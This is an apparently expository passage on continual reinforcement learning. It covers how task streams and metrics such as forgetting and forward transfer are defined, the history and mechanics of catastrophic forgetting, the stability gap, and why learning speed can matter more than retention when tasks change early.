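# Catastrophic forgetting and sample efficiency in agents that learn a stream of tasks

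## Task streams and how learning on them is scored

Continual reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn one task after another by trial and error, without starting from scratch each time. Two things commonly go wrong. Training on a new task can wipe out the agent's skill at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The agent can also run out of time to get good at a task before the next one arrives. This second problem is one of sample efficiency, which is how much performance an agent gains per step of interaction with its environment. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) criticized the field for concentrating too much on forgetting. Whether they were right depends on the stream of tasks and how learning is scored, and papers differ on both more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

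### Agents, rewards and tasks

In reinforcement learning, time runs in steps. At each step the agent finds the environment in some state $s$ (the position of a robot arm and the objects around it, say), takes an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less,

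$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value function $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$ is the return to expect when starting from state $s$ and following policy $\pi$.

Most interesting problems have too many states to list, so a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights), computes the policy, the value function or both. Learning adjusts the weights. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), learn only from experience that the current policy has just produced. Off-policy algorithms, such as DQN (deep Q-network) and SAC (soft actor-critic), can also learn from experience that an older or different policy produced. They usually store past experience in a replay buffer and mix it into later training.

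*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as a stationary Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ (the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$), a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "stationary" means that none of these components changes during the task. Often the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image.

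In principle, anything can change from one task to the next, even which actions exist, but benchmarks usually hold states and actions fixed and vary the reward, the dynamics and sometimes the observations (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*). Khetarpal and colleagues also describe the same streams as a world that never changes, in which the task is a part of the state that the agent cannot see. This hidden-state description makes it easier to see that an agent may do badly on an old task because it has guessed wrong about which task it faces, not because it has lost the skill.

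### The CT-graph

*The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small artificial environment in which an agent walks through a tree from a home state to one of the leaves. At every step the agent sees a small patterned image, slightly noisy and rotated each time. Some images belong to wait states, where the agent can move on only by choosing the action "wait". Others belong to decision states, where the path forks and the agent must pick a branch. Branching at a wait state or waiting at a decision state ends the episode and returns the agent home with no reward. One leaf gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and each task is defined by which leaf has the reward.

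With two branches at each fork and three forks on each path, the tree has 7 decision states, 15 wait states and 8 leaves. An agent that acts at random almost never reaches the reward, because a single action of the wrong kind ends the episode. Soltoggio and colleagues calculate that its chance is 1 in 16,875 per episode if the correct action at a wait state works only half the time. Once the agent has learned to wait at wait states and branch at decision states, its chance rises to 1 in 8. If it then tried the leaves one at a time without repeating any, it would find the reward after 4.5 episodes on average. Most of the difficulty of a CT-graph task therefore lies in a skill that all the tasks share, and an agent that retained this skill would learn the second task much faster than the first.

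The environment allows each of the usual kinds of change to be made separately. Moving the reward to another leaf changes only the reward function, drawing a new set of images changes the observations, and adding another fork to every path changes the dynamics. Moving the reward produces task interference, meaning that two tasks demand different actions in the same situation. At the first fork, the agent sees the same image in both tasks but must go left in one and right in the other. No single policy can solve both tasks unless it receives information about which one it is in.

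### What varies between streams

A task stream is a sequence of tasks, each of which the agent meets for a limited time. A task block is an uninterrupted stretch on the same task, and $B$ is its length in steps. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues, 2022) turned the eight-leaf tree into a stream called CT8, with eight tasks, one per leaf, and 102,400 steps on each.

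Block length matters mostly relative to how long the agent takes to converge, meaning that further practice no longer noticeably improves it. Pan and colleagues observe that most research assumes the agent gets enough steps on each task to learn it. Bossens and Sobey (2022), in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, drop that assumption. Their streams present 18 to 27 different tasks in random order, in blocks too short for full convergence on any of them, and a partly learned task may come back later. Retention is therefore more useful in these streams than in ones where tasks never return, where it helps only by speeding up new learning.

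Streams also differ in how much information the agent gets about task changes. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt through their recent history while their weights stay fixed. They ask what changes in an environment, how the change unfolds and how observable it is. These questions also apply to agents that update their weights. An announced boundary indicates that the task has changed, but not necessarily what the new task is. Task identity specifies the current task. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, note that identity can guide the choice of behaviour, whereas a boundary signal can trigger consolidation of what the agent has just learned.

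In Continual World, the most widely used stream of robot tasks, the agent is given the identity of each task. The stream draws on Meta-World, a suite of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated arm. Wołczyk and colleagues selected ten tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in a million steps, among them hammering, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg. This sequence is called CW10, and CW20 is the same sequence run twice, for 20 million steps in all. The agent receives 12 numbers, the coordinates of the gripper and the relevant objects, and outputs 4 numbers that move the arm and the gripper. The 12 inputs do not identify the task, so the policy network has a separate output layer, or head, for each task, and the experimenters select the head.

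*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) uses streams at the other extreme, where changes come without notice. In Non-stationary Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and every 10,000 steps two entries of its observation swap places. In the paper's version of Jelly Bean World, an endless grid of items to collect, the reward for some items switches between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a foraging world that the agent sees only part of, and one variant generates new tasks endlessly.

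| Stream | What changes | Block length in steps | Do tasks recur? | Does the agent get the task identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT8 | which leaf pays | 102,400 | no | yes |
| CW20 | the robot's job | 1,000,000 | each comes twice | yes |
| Jelly Bean World (modified) | the reward for some items | 150,000 | yes, two alternate | no |
| Non-stationary Catch | order of the observation's entries | 10,000 | only by chance | no |

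### The standard scores

Let $p_i(t)$ be the agent's performance on task $i$ after $t$ steps of the stream, usually a success rate between 0 and 1. The stream has $N$ tasks with $B$ steps each, so it ends at $T = N \cdot B$. Experimenters periodically pause training and test the agent on all the tasks, including those it has finished and those it has not yet started.

Average performance is the mean over all tasks at the end of the stream:

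$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(T).$$

Forgetting of task $i$ is its performance at the end of its own block minus its performance at the end of the stream:

$$F_i = p_i(i \cdot B) - p_i(T).$$

Forward transfer is how much earlier tasks speed up the learning of a new one. Wołczyk and colleagues measure it with the area under the learning curve, or AUC, which amounts to the average performance over the block. They compare this with the AUC of a single-task learner that starts from scratch and gets the same number of steps:

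$$\mathrm{FT}_i = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_i - \mathrm{AUC}_i^{\text{single}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_i^{\text{single}}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_i = \frac{1}{B}\int_{(i-1)B}^{iB} p_i(t)\,dt.$$

The denominator is the gap between the single-task learner's score and a perfect score. A score of 1 would mean perfect performance from the first step, 0 means no benefit from earlier tasks, and a negative score means negative transfer, where earlier tasks made learning slower or worse.

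For example, an agent might learn two CT-graph tasks, task A and then task B. Its success rate on task A is 0.9 at the end of that task's block. At the end of the stream, its success rate is 0.3 on task A and 0.8 on task B. Average performance is $(0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55$, and forgetting of task A is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. If the agent's AUC on task B is 0.5 and an agent that learns task B from scratch gets 0.4, forward transfer is $(0.5 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) \approx 0.17$, which means that learning task A first closed about a sixth of the gap between the from-scratch AUC and a perfect AUC of 1.

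Forgetting of task B is always zero, since its block ends when the stream does. Wołczyk and colleagues average over all $N$ tasks and would report forgetting of 0.3 for this agent. Pan and colleagues leave out the last task and would report 0.6. They also count any improvement on an old task as zero forgetting and track these improvements separately as backward transfer. The choice of denominator makes little difference in a stream of ten tasks, but with two or three tasks its effect can outweigh the differences between methods.

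The forward-transfer formula magnifies differences in AUC when a fresh learner already does well. If the single-task AUC is 0.9 and the continual agent manages 0.1, forward transfer is −8. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues report an average of −7.39 for one method on CW10, which does not mean that the method learned seven times slower. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided tasks that a fresh learner does perfectly throughout, because the formula would divide by zero. To estimate what a good agent should achieve, they also trained a network on one task and then another, for every pair of their tasks, and measured the forward transfer. Taking the most helpful earlier task for each task in CW20 and averaging the transfer gives 0.46, which an agent could beat by combining what it learned from several tasks.

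Two further scores look at learning speed or total payoff more directly. Steps to a threshold is the number of steps an agent needs on a task before its performance first reaches some level $\theta$:

$$\tau_i(\theta) = \min\{\, t \ge 0 : p_i((i-1)B + t) \ge \theta \,\}.$$

Pan and colleagues list the number of steps an agent takes to reach a fixed performance level as the usual measure of sample efficiency. It is easy to interpret, but an agent that never reaches the level within its block gets no score, and when blocks are short this can happen to most agents. Run and Ding propose a related measure, recovery time, which counts the steps after a change until the agent's performance, smoothed over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction of the reward the best policy would get under the new conditions. A fixed threshold can be trivial on one task and impossible on another. Tying it to the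 best policy avoids this problem, but requires knowing how much reward that policy gets.

Lifetime average reward is the mean of all the rewards the agent collects while learning, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$. Bossens and Sobey compute it for each combination of stored policy and task, since they also use it to choose between policies. They prefer it to the jumpstart (the head start in performance at the start of a new task) because a strong start may not lead to good performance later, and to final performance because that is unknown while the agent is still learning. Every step of poor performance lowers the score, but forgetting lowers it directly only if the forgotten task returns. On CT8, where each task comes once, an agent could forget every leaf it found and lose no lifetime reward, as long as the forgetting did not slow down the next task. The choice of score can therefore determine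 whether forgetting or learning speed appears to limit an agent.

### Why zero forgetting proves little

An agent that never learns task A has a success rate of 0 at both the end of the block and the end of the stream. Its forgetting is therefore zero, the same as that of an agent with perfect retention.

An agent that learns task A to 0.9 and then stops updating its weights has zero forgetting. In the CT-graph, it keeps walking to task A's leaf for the rest of the stream and scores 0 on task B. Its average performance is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.55 of the agent that forgot most of task A, and its forward transfer to task B is $(0 - 0.4)/0.6 \approx -0.67$. Meinert and colleagues mention that an agent can also look stable by replaying all past experience or by keeping a separate model for every task. Both methods preserve old skills, but the storage or network size they need grows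 with the length of the stream.

Slow learning also lowers the forgetting score, because an agent that reaches only 0.2 on a task cannot lose more than 0.2 afterwards. Shortening the blocks therefore tends to reduce measured forgetting without improving retention, so it is risky to compare forgetting between streams with different block lengths or between methods that learn at very different speeds. Reporting $p_i(i \cdot B)$, the level the agent reached by the end of each block, alongside the forgetting score mostly solves this problem.

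Measuring only at the end of the stream also misses temporary losses. Meinert and colleagues describe a stability gap, a sharp drop in performance on old tasks just after a switch, followed by recovery. Suppose a third task follows in the example above, and performance on task A falls from 0.9 to 0.3 during the second block and returns to 0.9 during the third. The forgetting formula gives 0. *ACCRUE* (2026), a paper on continual learning for robot foundation models, uses a companion score that averages the loss over every later stage, which would give 0.3 here. The second score seems fairer for a robot that has to work while its performance is down.

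The same paper uses the name "forward transfer" for a different measure, the average success rate during training on the new task, with no single-task learner subtracted. Task B would score 0.5 on this measure and 0.17 under Continual World's formula. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark suite built on video games and simulated household tasks, uses zero-shot forward transfer, which is performance on a task before any training on it. In the CT-graph, this could easily be 0 for an agent that goes on to learn the new leaf in a handful of episodes. When tasks return in cycles, forward and backward transfer are no longer clearly separate, so *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) makes no numerical distinction between them.

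### What experiments usually grant the agent

All of these scores describe an agent under test conditions, and the conditions tend to be generous. Meinert and colleagues offer a yardstick in the form of ten desiderata, properties they would like a continual agent and its evaluation to have. They call the list opinionated, and say that an agent might learn continually without meeting all of it. One item concerns the test itself: the agent should receive no task identities or boundaries, live one uninterrupted life without resets, and keep updating throughout. Three concern the system's resources and organisation, namely bounded storage and computation, computation that scales with the difficulty of the problem, and control over what it senses. The other six are behaviours:

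- keeping old abilities while staying able to learn new ones
- remembering over long periods, and crediting actions whose consequences come late
- learning reusable skills before any reward calls for them
- predicting the consequences of actions with a model of the world
- weighing outcomes against each other across time, goals and risk
- planning with several overlapping subplans

Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten.

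The usual experiment departs from the test conditions on that list in several ways. Continual World and CT8 both supply the task identity, which removes the problem of interference, because an agent can keep a separate head or set of weights for each task and never has to work out which task it faces. Nearly all streams also consist of episodes, with a reset at the end of each. A reset lets the agent sample the same starting situation repeatedly, and it can undo damage, refill an exhausted resource or get the agent out of a corner. A wrong move in the CT-graph wastes only the rest of one short episode. One exception, noted by Meinert and colleagues, is an experiment by Anand and Precup in Jelly Bean World, in which the rewards flip on a hidden schedule during a single continuous run without the agent being told.

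Tuning is the least visible advantage given to the agent. Deep reinforcement-learning algorithms have many hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (the size of each weight update) that the designer fixes in advance. Mesbahi and colleagues count more than 14 in DQN. Researchers usually run the agent through the whole stream under many settings and report the best result, which is impossible for an agent that has only one lifetime. Mesbahi and colleagues instead propose tuning on the first $k$ percent of the agent's lifetime, freezing the settings, and then running the agent for its full lifetime.

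With $k = 1$, DQN was tuned for 100,000 steps and run for 10 million. Its performance collapsed after the tuning period, both in Non-stationary Catch and in a cart-pole balancing task where nothing changes. SAC was tuned on the first 10,000 steps of a million-step run in which a simulated four-legged robot has to switch from walking to running halfway through. It learned almost nothing about running. Longer tuning helped. In Catch, tuning on one percent of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, and tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. This suggests that a short trial favours settings that learn fast at first but perform poorly later. Several modifications that preserve a network's ability to keep learning did much better when tuned on only one percent of the lifetime.

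That result complicates published comparisons, since learning speed and durability both depend on settings that most experimenters choose using results from the whole stream. Continual World bases this choice on $P(T)$, average performance at the end of the sequence. Its forward-transfer figures therefore describe agents tuned to finish well, and tuning mainly for fast learning of each new task might have led to different settings.

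## What catastrophic forgetting is and why it happens

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on later tasks causes a large loss of performance on an earlier one. An experimenter can check the cause by saving a copy of the agent's weights at the end of a task's block and later testing both the copy and the current weights on that task. If the copy still does well and the current weights do badly, the training in between caused the loss. This rules out the possibility that the agent never learned the task or that the task became harder. The experimenter also has to tell the agent which task it faces, because an agent that guesses wrong can appear to have lost the skill. Slower learning of new tasks is a separate problem, called negative transfer or loss of plasticity.

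How large the loss has to be is less clear. The word "catastrophic" comes from a comparison with human memory, which usually fades gradually.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989, when psychologists were using small neural networks as models of memory. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1 until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 that contain a 2. Within one to five trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and after 15 trials the network got none of them right. Even its answers to 2+1 and 1+2, which belong to both sets, went badly wrong in the first trials on the new set.

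McCloskey and Cohen compared their network with people, using a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood. Volunteers had learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then the same syllables with different adjectives. They forgot the old pairs gradually, and still recalled about half of them after an amount of new practice that left the network with almost none. The network had enough capacity for both lists, since it readily learned both when training mixed them. McCloskey and Cohen also tried more hidden units, other learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these reduced the forgetting much.

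Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could recognize items they had studied. The networks studied items one after another and rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unseen ones also did not improve steadily with more learning, whereas people get better at this with practice.

These tests measured whether the old answers were still right, which can overstate the damage. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings, meaning how quickly a network relearned the old material. Some networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned it very quickly, although French notes that later work found cases where they did not. He also describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again. The rats switched back no faster than they had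 first switched, so the original learning had apparently left no savings. For an agent whose tasks return, the harm from forgetting is the time spent relearning, which depends largely on savings.

### Two weights are enough

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Its output is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a training step on input $x$ with target $y$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(f(x) - y\big)\,x,$$

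where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Task A asks for output 1 on input (1, 1). Starting from zero, training raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). Task B asks for output 0 on input (1, 0). The current output is 0.5, so the weights have to change, but the second input is zero and only the first weight moves. It goes to 0, which solves task B. The output on task A is now 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1.

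Any weights that add up to 1 solve task A, and any weights whose first entry is 0 solve task B, so only (0, 1) solves both. Training on B alone does not favor (0, 1) over other solutions to B, so it stops at the nearest one, (0, 0.5). A learner that kept training on A alongside B would end up at (0, 1).

How much a step on task B disturbs task A depends on the overlap between their inputs:

$$\Delta f(x_A) = -\eta\,\big(f(x_B) - y_B\big)\,(x_A \cdot x_B).$$

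Here the overlap $x_A \cdot x_B$ is 1. If task B had used the input (1, −1), the overlap would have been 0 and training on B could not have changed the output on A. In larger networks, forgetting depends mostly on the overlap between the internal patterns of activity that the inputs produce. French reviews many early attempts to reduce this overlap, for example by letting only a few units be active at a time. These attempts reduced forgetting, but networks with such sparse patterns tended to generalise less well to new examples. This is not surprising, since overlap also lets practice on one task help with another. Unlike the two-weight model, larger networks can also lose their performance abruptly after a very small change in the weights.

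If tasks A and B alternate, forgetting in the two-weight model shrinks. Retraining on A moves the weights to (0.25, 0.75), and retraining on B moves them to (0, 0.75), which gives an output of 0.75 on A. The loss halves with each round, so the model converges to the shared solution even though it trains on only one task at a time.

### When no shared solution exists

Suppose instead that both tasks use the input (1, 0), with target 1 in task A and target 0 in task B. The first weight would have to be both 1 and 0. Alternating between the tasks keeps moving it back and forth, and the loss never shrinks. Training on both together leaves the weight at 0.5, which is wrong for both. This is task interference, and giving the model information about the task fixes it. For example, if a third input is 1 in task A and 0 in task B, the weights (0, 0, 1) solve both.

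Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, argue that researchers should distinguish interference from forgetting. They use images that each contain two handwritten digits. One task is to name the top-left digit and the other is to name the bottom-right digit, so the images are the same and only the correct answers differ. A network with a single output layer lost almost all of its skill at the first task while learning the second, even with established methods for preventing forgetting. Giving each task its own output layer prevented this loss.

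In another experiment, an agent received rewards for holding a pendulum at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other. An agent that learned from one replay buffer with experience from both tasks held it at 0°, which corresponds to the compromise weight of 0.5. Replay did not resolve the conflict because the buffer contained the same situations with contradictory rewards.

Another experiment in the OWL paper separates forgetting from conflict between tasks. Agents learned five small mazes, with 750,000 steps on each and three rounds through the whole set. An agent with a single policy and a shared replay buffer finished with a score of 0.01, though some runs did much better. OWL has one head per task and a penalty on changing important weights in the layers that all tasks share. It scored 0.85 when told which maze it was in. Without the penalty it scored 0.45, and this drop is due to forgetting,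 since the separate heads had already removed the conflict. When OWL had to choose a head itself, based on how well each head's value estimates fitted the rewards, it scored 0.59.

Whether two tasks interfere depends on what the agent can observe. The five mazes can look identical from the starting position, but exploring reveals the differences, so an agent with a good memory might solve them all with one policy. Memory would not help an agent that is shown a single image of two digits and isn't told which one to name.

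### What reinforcement learning adds

Everything so far applies to any neural network, but reinforcement learning adds another problem because the agent produces its own data by acting. If its skill in some part of the environment declines, it may stop reaching that part and so stop getting the experience that would repair the skill. Ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, avoids this problem because the data don't depend on what the network does.

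Value estimates are another route for damage, because the agent builds them on other estimates. Q-learning, the algorithm underlying DQN, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state $s'$. Take a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the end and $\gamma = 0.9$. The correct values of moving forward are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If training on another task knocks the last estimate down to 0.5, further practice in the first two states pulls their estimates towards 0.405 and 0.45, although neither the corridor nor the reward has changed. Only when the agent gets to the end again does the real reward correct the error.

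Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, isolate the problem of unvisited states in an environment called AppleRetrieval. The agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. Its observation $o$ is a single number, $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back. It steps right with probability $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

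The agent first trained on the way back only, and then on the whole trip. In this second stage, it practised only walking right until it reached the apple. When the apple was far away, the agent rarely reached it early in training and forgot how to walk home. Forgetting was also worse for small $c$, which the overlap rule explains. If $b$ is treated as a weight on a constant input of 1, the inputs are $(-c, 1)$ on the way out and $(c, 1)$ on the way back, and their overlap is $1 - c^2$. The overlap is zero when $c = 1$, but when $c$ is close to 0, each step of training towards "go right" on the way out pushes almost equally hard towards "go right" on the way back.

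### Forgetting while fine-tuning a pretrained agent

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on a new task. Wołczyk and colleagues claim that it often fails in reinforcement learning for the reason AppleRetrieval illustrates. They divide the new task's states into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only by getting through the CLOSE ones. An agent can start the new task already skilled in the FAR states and lose that skill while it practises on the CLOSE ones.

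In RoboticSequence, a simulated robot arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained agent had 100% success on the last two subtasks but could not do the first two. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, success on the wall-pushing subtask had fallen to 0, although the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. When the agent relearned this subtask, it ended up with a different policy, so the earlier skill had contributed little. The agent completed all four subtasks 80% of the time when fine-tuning included a loss term that kept its actions close to the pretrained policy's on stored states from the last two subtasks.

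An agent practised the video game Montezuma's Revenge only from the seventh room onward, then had to play from the beginning. Its success rate in the seventh room dropped until it began reaching that room again, after about 20 million steps, and never fully recovered. With retention methods, the success rate stayed roughly level.

NetHack, a text-based dungeon game with randomly generated levels, shows that the agent need not be ignorant of the CLOSE states. The pretrained policy had learned by imitating 115 billion moves of a rule-based bot and scored over 5,000 points, but its imitation was imperfect and it rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning therefore began with experience almost entirely from that level, and the policy for deeper levels decayed. Over 1,000 test games with the final weights, the results were:

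| Training | Mean score | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal of the bot's games | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy in the states the agent visits | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed most of what the agent could do, while the best method roughly doubled the previous record for a neural network in this setting. The runs with retention methods also had the entropy bonus switched off, a term that rewards varied behaviour, and this might explain some of the gap. Wołczyk and colleagues add that retention can hold an agent back if its pretrained policy is poor, and that they did not test models with more than a billion weights.

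These experiments make it harder to treat forgetting and learning speed as rival explanations. The agent learns only one new task and is never scored on its old ones, yet forgetting still shows up as slow learning.

### Does forgetting depend on how different the tasks are?

In the two-weight model, it does. Let task B's input have length 1 and make an angle $\theta$ with task A's input, and choose its target so that (0, 1) still solves both tasks. After training on A and then on B, the output on A has fallen by

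$$\sin\theta\,\cos\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\theta.$$

This forgetting is 0 when the inputs point in the same direction, because the tasks agree completely, and at 90°, because they don't overlap. It is greatest at 45°, the angle in the original example. Experiments with supervised networks have also found the most forgetting when tasks are moderately similar.

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents to cross a network of nodes from west to east in as few steps as possible. Each agent practised for 2,500 episodes on one network and 2,500 on a distorted version, then returned to the original. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three network sizes, with ten levels of distortion, and measured forgetting as the change in the number of steps. This change varied widely, up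 to about 7,000 steps. At the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was highest for the most similar networks, about half as large for somewhat less similar ones, and rose again for very different ones. There was no such pattern at the largest size, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of task difference on its own.

This is only weak evidence that difference does not matter. Graham took the absolute value of the change, so an agent that improved on the old network counts as having forgotten. Agents in the test also chose actions partly at random, and the randomness was strong far from the goal. With the thesis's settings, an agent 20 steps from the goal that had learned the correct values would be only about 1.3 times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it.

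The agents also stored their values in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, not in a neural network. A table has no shared weights, so practice in one state cannot overwrite another state's entry through overlapping inputs. The agents' losses came mostly from states that appeared in both of the networks they navigated but had a different best move in each. Because the agents were not told which network they were on, this is closer to task interference than to catastrophic forgetting.

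### Drops that recover

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named the stability gap, the temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks after a switch to a new one. They tested image classifiers after every weight update while training them with replay. On a stream of 20 tasks, average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy that earlier tasks reached during training averaged 0.5%.

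Their explanation is that replay has almost nothing to correct at the moment of the switch. The network already handles the stored examples well, so the new task alone determines the first updates, and the old examples affect training only after the errors on them have grown. Some of what looks like retention is therefore relearning. The two-weight model behaves the same way. When it starts from (0.5, 0.5) and trains on tasks A and B together with a learning rate of 0.1, its output on A falls from 1 to 0.86 in eight steps and takes about 80 steps in all to return to 0.99.

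Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents have the same problem. They made three versions of a balancing task, each of which mixes the four numbers describing the state in a different way, and told the agent which version it was on. After each switch, the agent kept training on every version it had met, with equal experience from each. They ran four algorithms 50 times each and tested the agents every 15 steps early in each task. With all four algorithms, performance on an old version dropped sharply after at least one switch, then partly or fully recovered.

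For SAC and its variant for discrete actions, Pusch and colleagues also tested weights on the straight line between the weights at the end of one task and at the end of the next. Performance on the earlier task stayed high along the line. For these algorithms, then, the drop in performance comes from the path that training takes between the two sets of weights, since the straight path avoids it.

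The gap can appear without a change of task. *Chunking* (2023) reports sudden drops in accuracy in nearly all its experiments when a classifier moves on to a new portion of data from the same source. Larger differences between datasets make the gap worse. De Lange and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the one before. When they raised the rotation between sets from 10° to 80°, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average minimum accuracy on earlier sets fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

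It seems reasonable to count these drops as forgetting, since later training causes them and they can be very large. It also seems reasonable to report how long they last, because a drop fully affects an agent that needs the old skill at the time but may not affect one that needs it much later. Temporary losses are also more likely to become permanent when blocks are short. If a third task replaced the first two after 20 steps in the two-weight model, the output on A would still be 0.90.

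### Skills that may never be needed again

An agent that can no longer reach an old leaf in CT8 loses no reward, but this still counts as forgetting, because the definition concerns performance on the old task, whatever its value. It is difficult to tell which losses are harmless, because the agent usually has to decide before it knows what it will need.

NetHack has a branch of levels based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Solving them brings no immediate reward, so the fine-tuned agent turned to behaviour that brought reward sooner and lost the skill. Wołczyk and colleagues consider this unsurprising, but point out that completing the levels unlocks equipment that is crucial later in the game. They leave to future work the question of how to tell which behaviours an agent should forget.

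Every later task may need part of a skill that is no longer useful as a whole. In the CT-graph, if the weight updates that erase the path to an old leaf also erase the rule for when to wait and when to branch, the agent has to relearn that rule before it can find the next reward.

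## Why learning speed sets the limit when tasks change early

An agent cannot lose a skill that it never had. This is the starting point of an argument that slow learning, more than forgetting, holds back an agent whose tasks change before it has mastered them:

1. An agent can forget only what it has learned.
2. If a block ends long before convergence, the agent has learned little.
3. Most of the shortfall is therefore skill that the agent never acquired, and only faster learning removes it.

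The first premise is true almost by definition, since a success rate cannot fall below 0. The second premise assumes that the agent starts the task with no useful skill. The pretrained NetHack agent started with a lot of skill and lost most of it during fine-tuning, so the argument does not cover agents like that one. The third premise is the contentious one, because remembering something might help an agent learn faster.

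### The arithmetic of one block

Suppose that an agent starts a task with a success rate of 0, and that its success rate after $n$ steps of practice is

$$p(n) = 1 - e^{-n/c}.$$

The time constant $c$ measures how slowly the agent learns. The agent closes 63% of the remaining gap to perfect performance every $c$ steps of practice, so it has nearly converged after about $5c$ steps. When a block of length $B$ ends, the unlearned part of the task is $e^{-B/c}$, so the agent can later forget at most $1 - e^{-B/c}$.

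| Block length | Unlearned part | Most the agent can forget |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1c$ | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| $0.69c$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $5c$ | 0.007 | 0.993 |

With blocks of $0.1c$, a method that prevented all forgetting would preserve at most 0.095, leaving the learner 0.905 short of the maximum. In a 2026 comparison, learners that started every task from scratch scored low for this reason, even though they forgot nothing. With blocks of $5c$, faster learning can add at most 0.007 to the final level, while forgetting can remove nearly all of it. The most that faster learning can add equals the most that forgetting can remove at $B = c \ln 2 \approx 0.69c$.

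Whether a task changes early therefore depends on how fast the agent learns. A block of 100,000 steps is short for an agent with a time constant of a million steps but long for one with a time constant of 10,000.

The curve is only an illustration. Real learning curves often start with a long flat stretch, especially when rewards are as sparse as in the CT-graph. This strengthens the argument for a single block, because if the block ends before performance starts to improve, the agent hasn't yet learned anything it could forget. Formal bounds on sample efficiency also support the argument, since they set a minimum on the experience that an unfamiliar task requires.

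### When tasks return

This arithmetic covers only one block at a time, which is its main weakness. Suppose the agent visits the same task ten times, for $0.1c$ steps each, with other tasks in between. If it forgets everything between visits, it starts from 0 each time and never passes 0.095. If it retains everything, the visits add up to $c$ steps of practice and it reaches $1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$. Doubling the forgetful agent's learning speed raises its peak only to 0.18, and it would have to learn ten times faster to reach 0.63.

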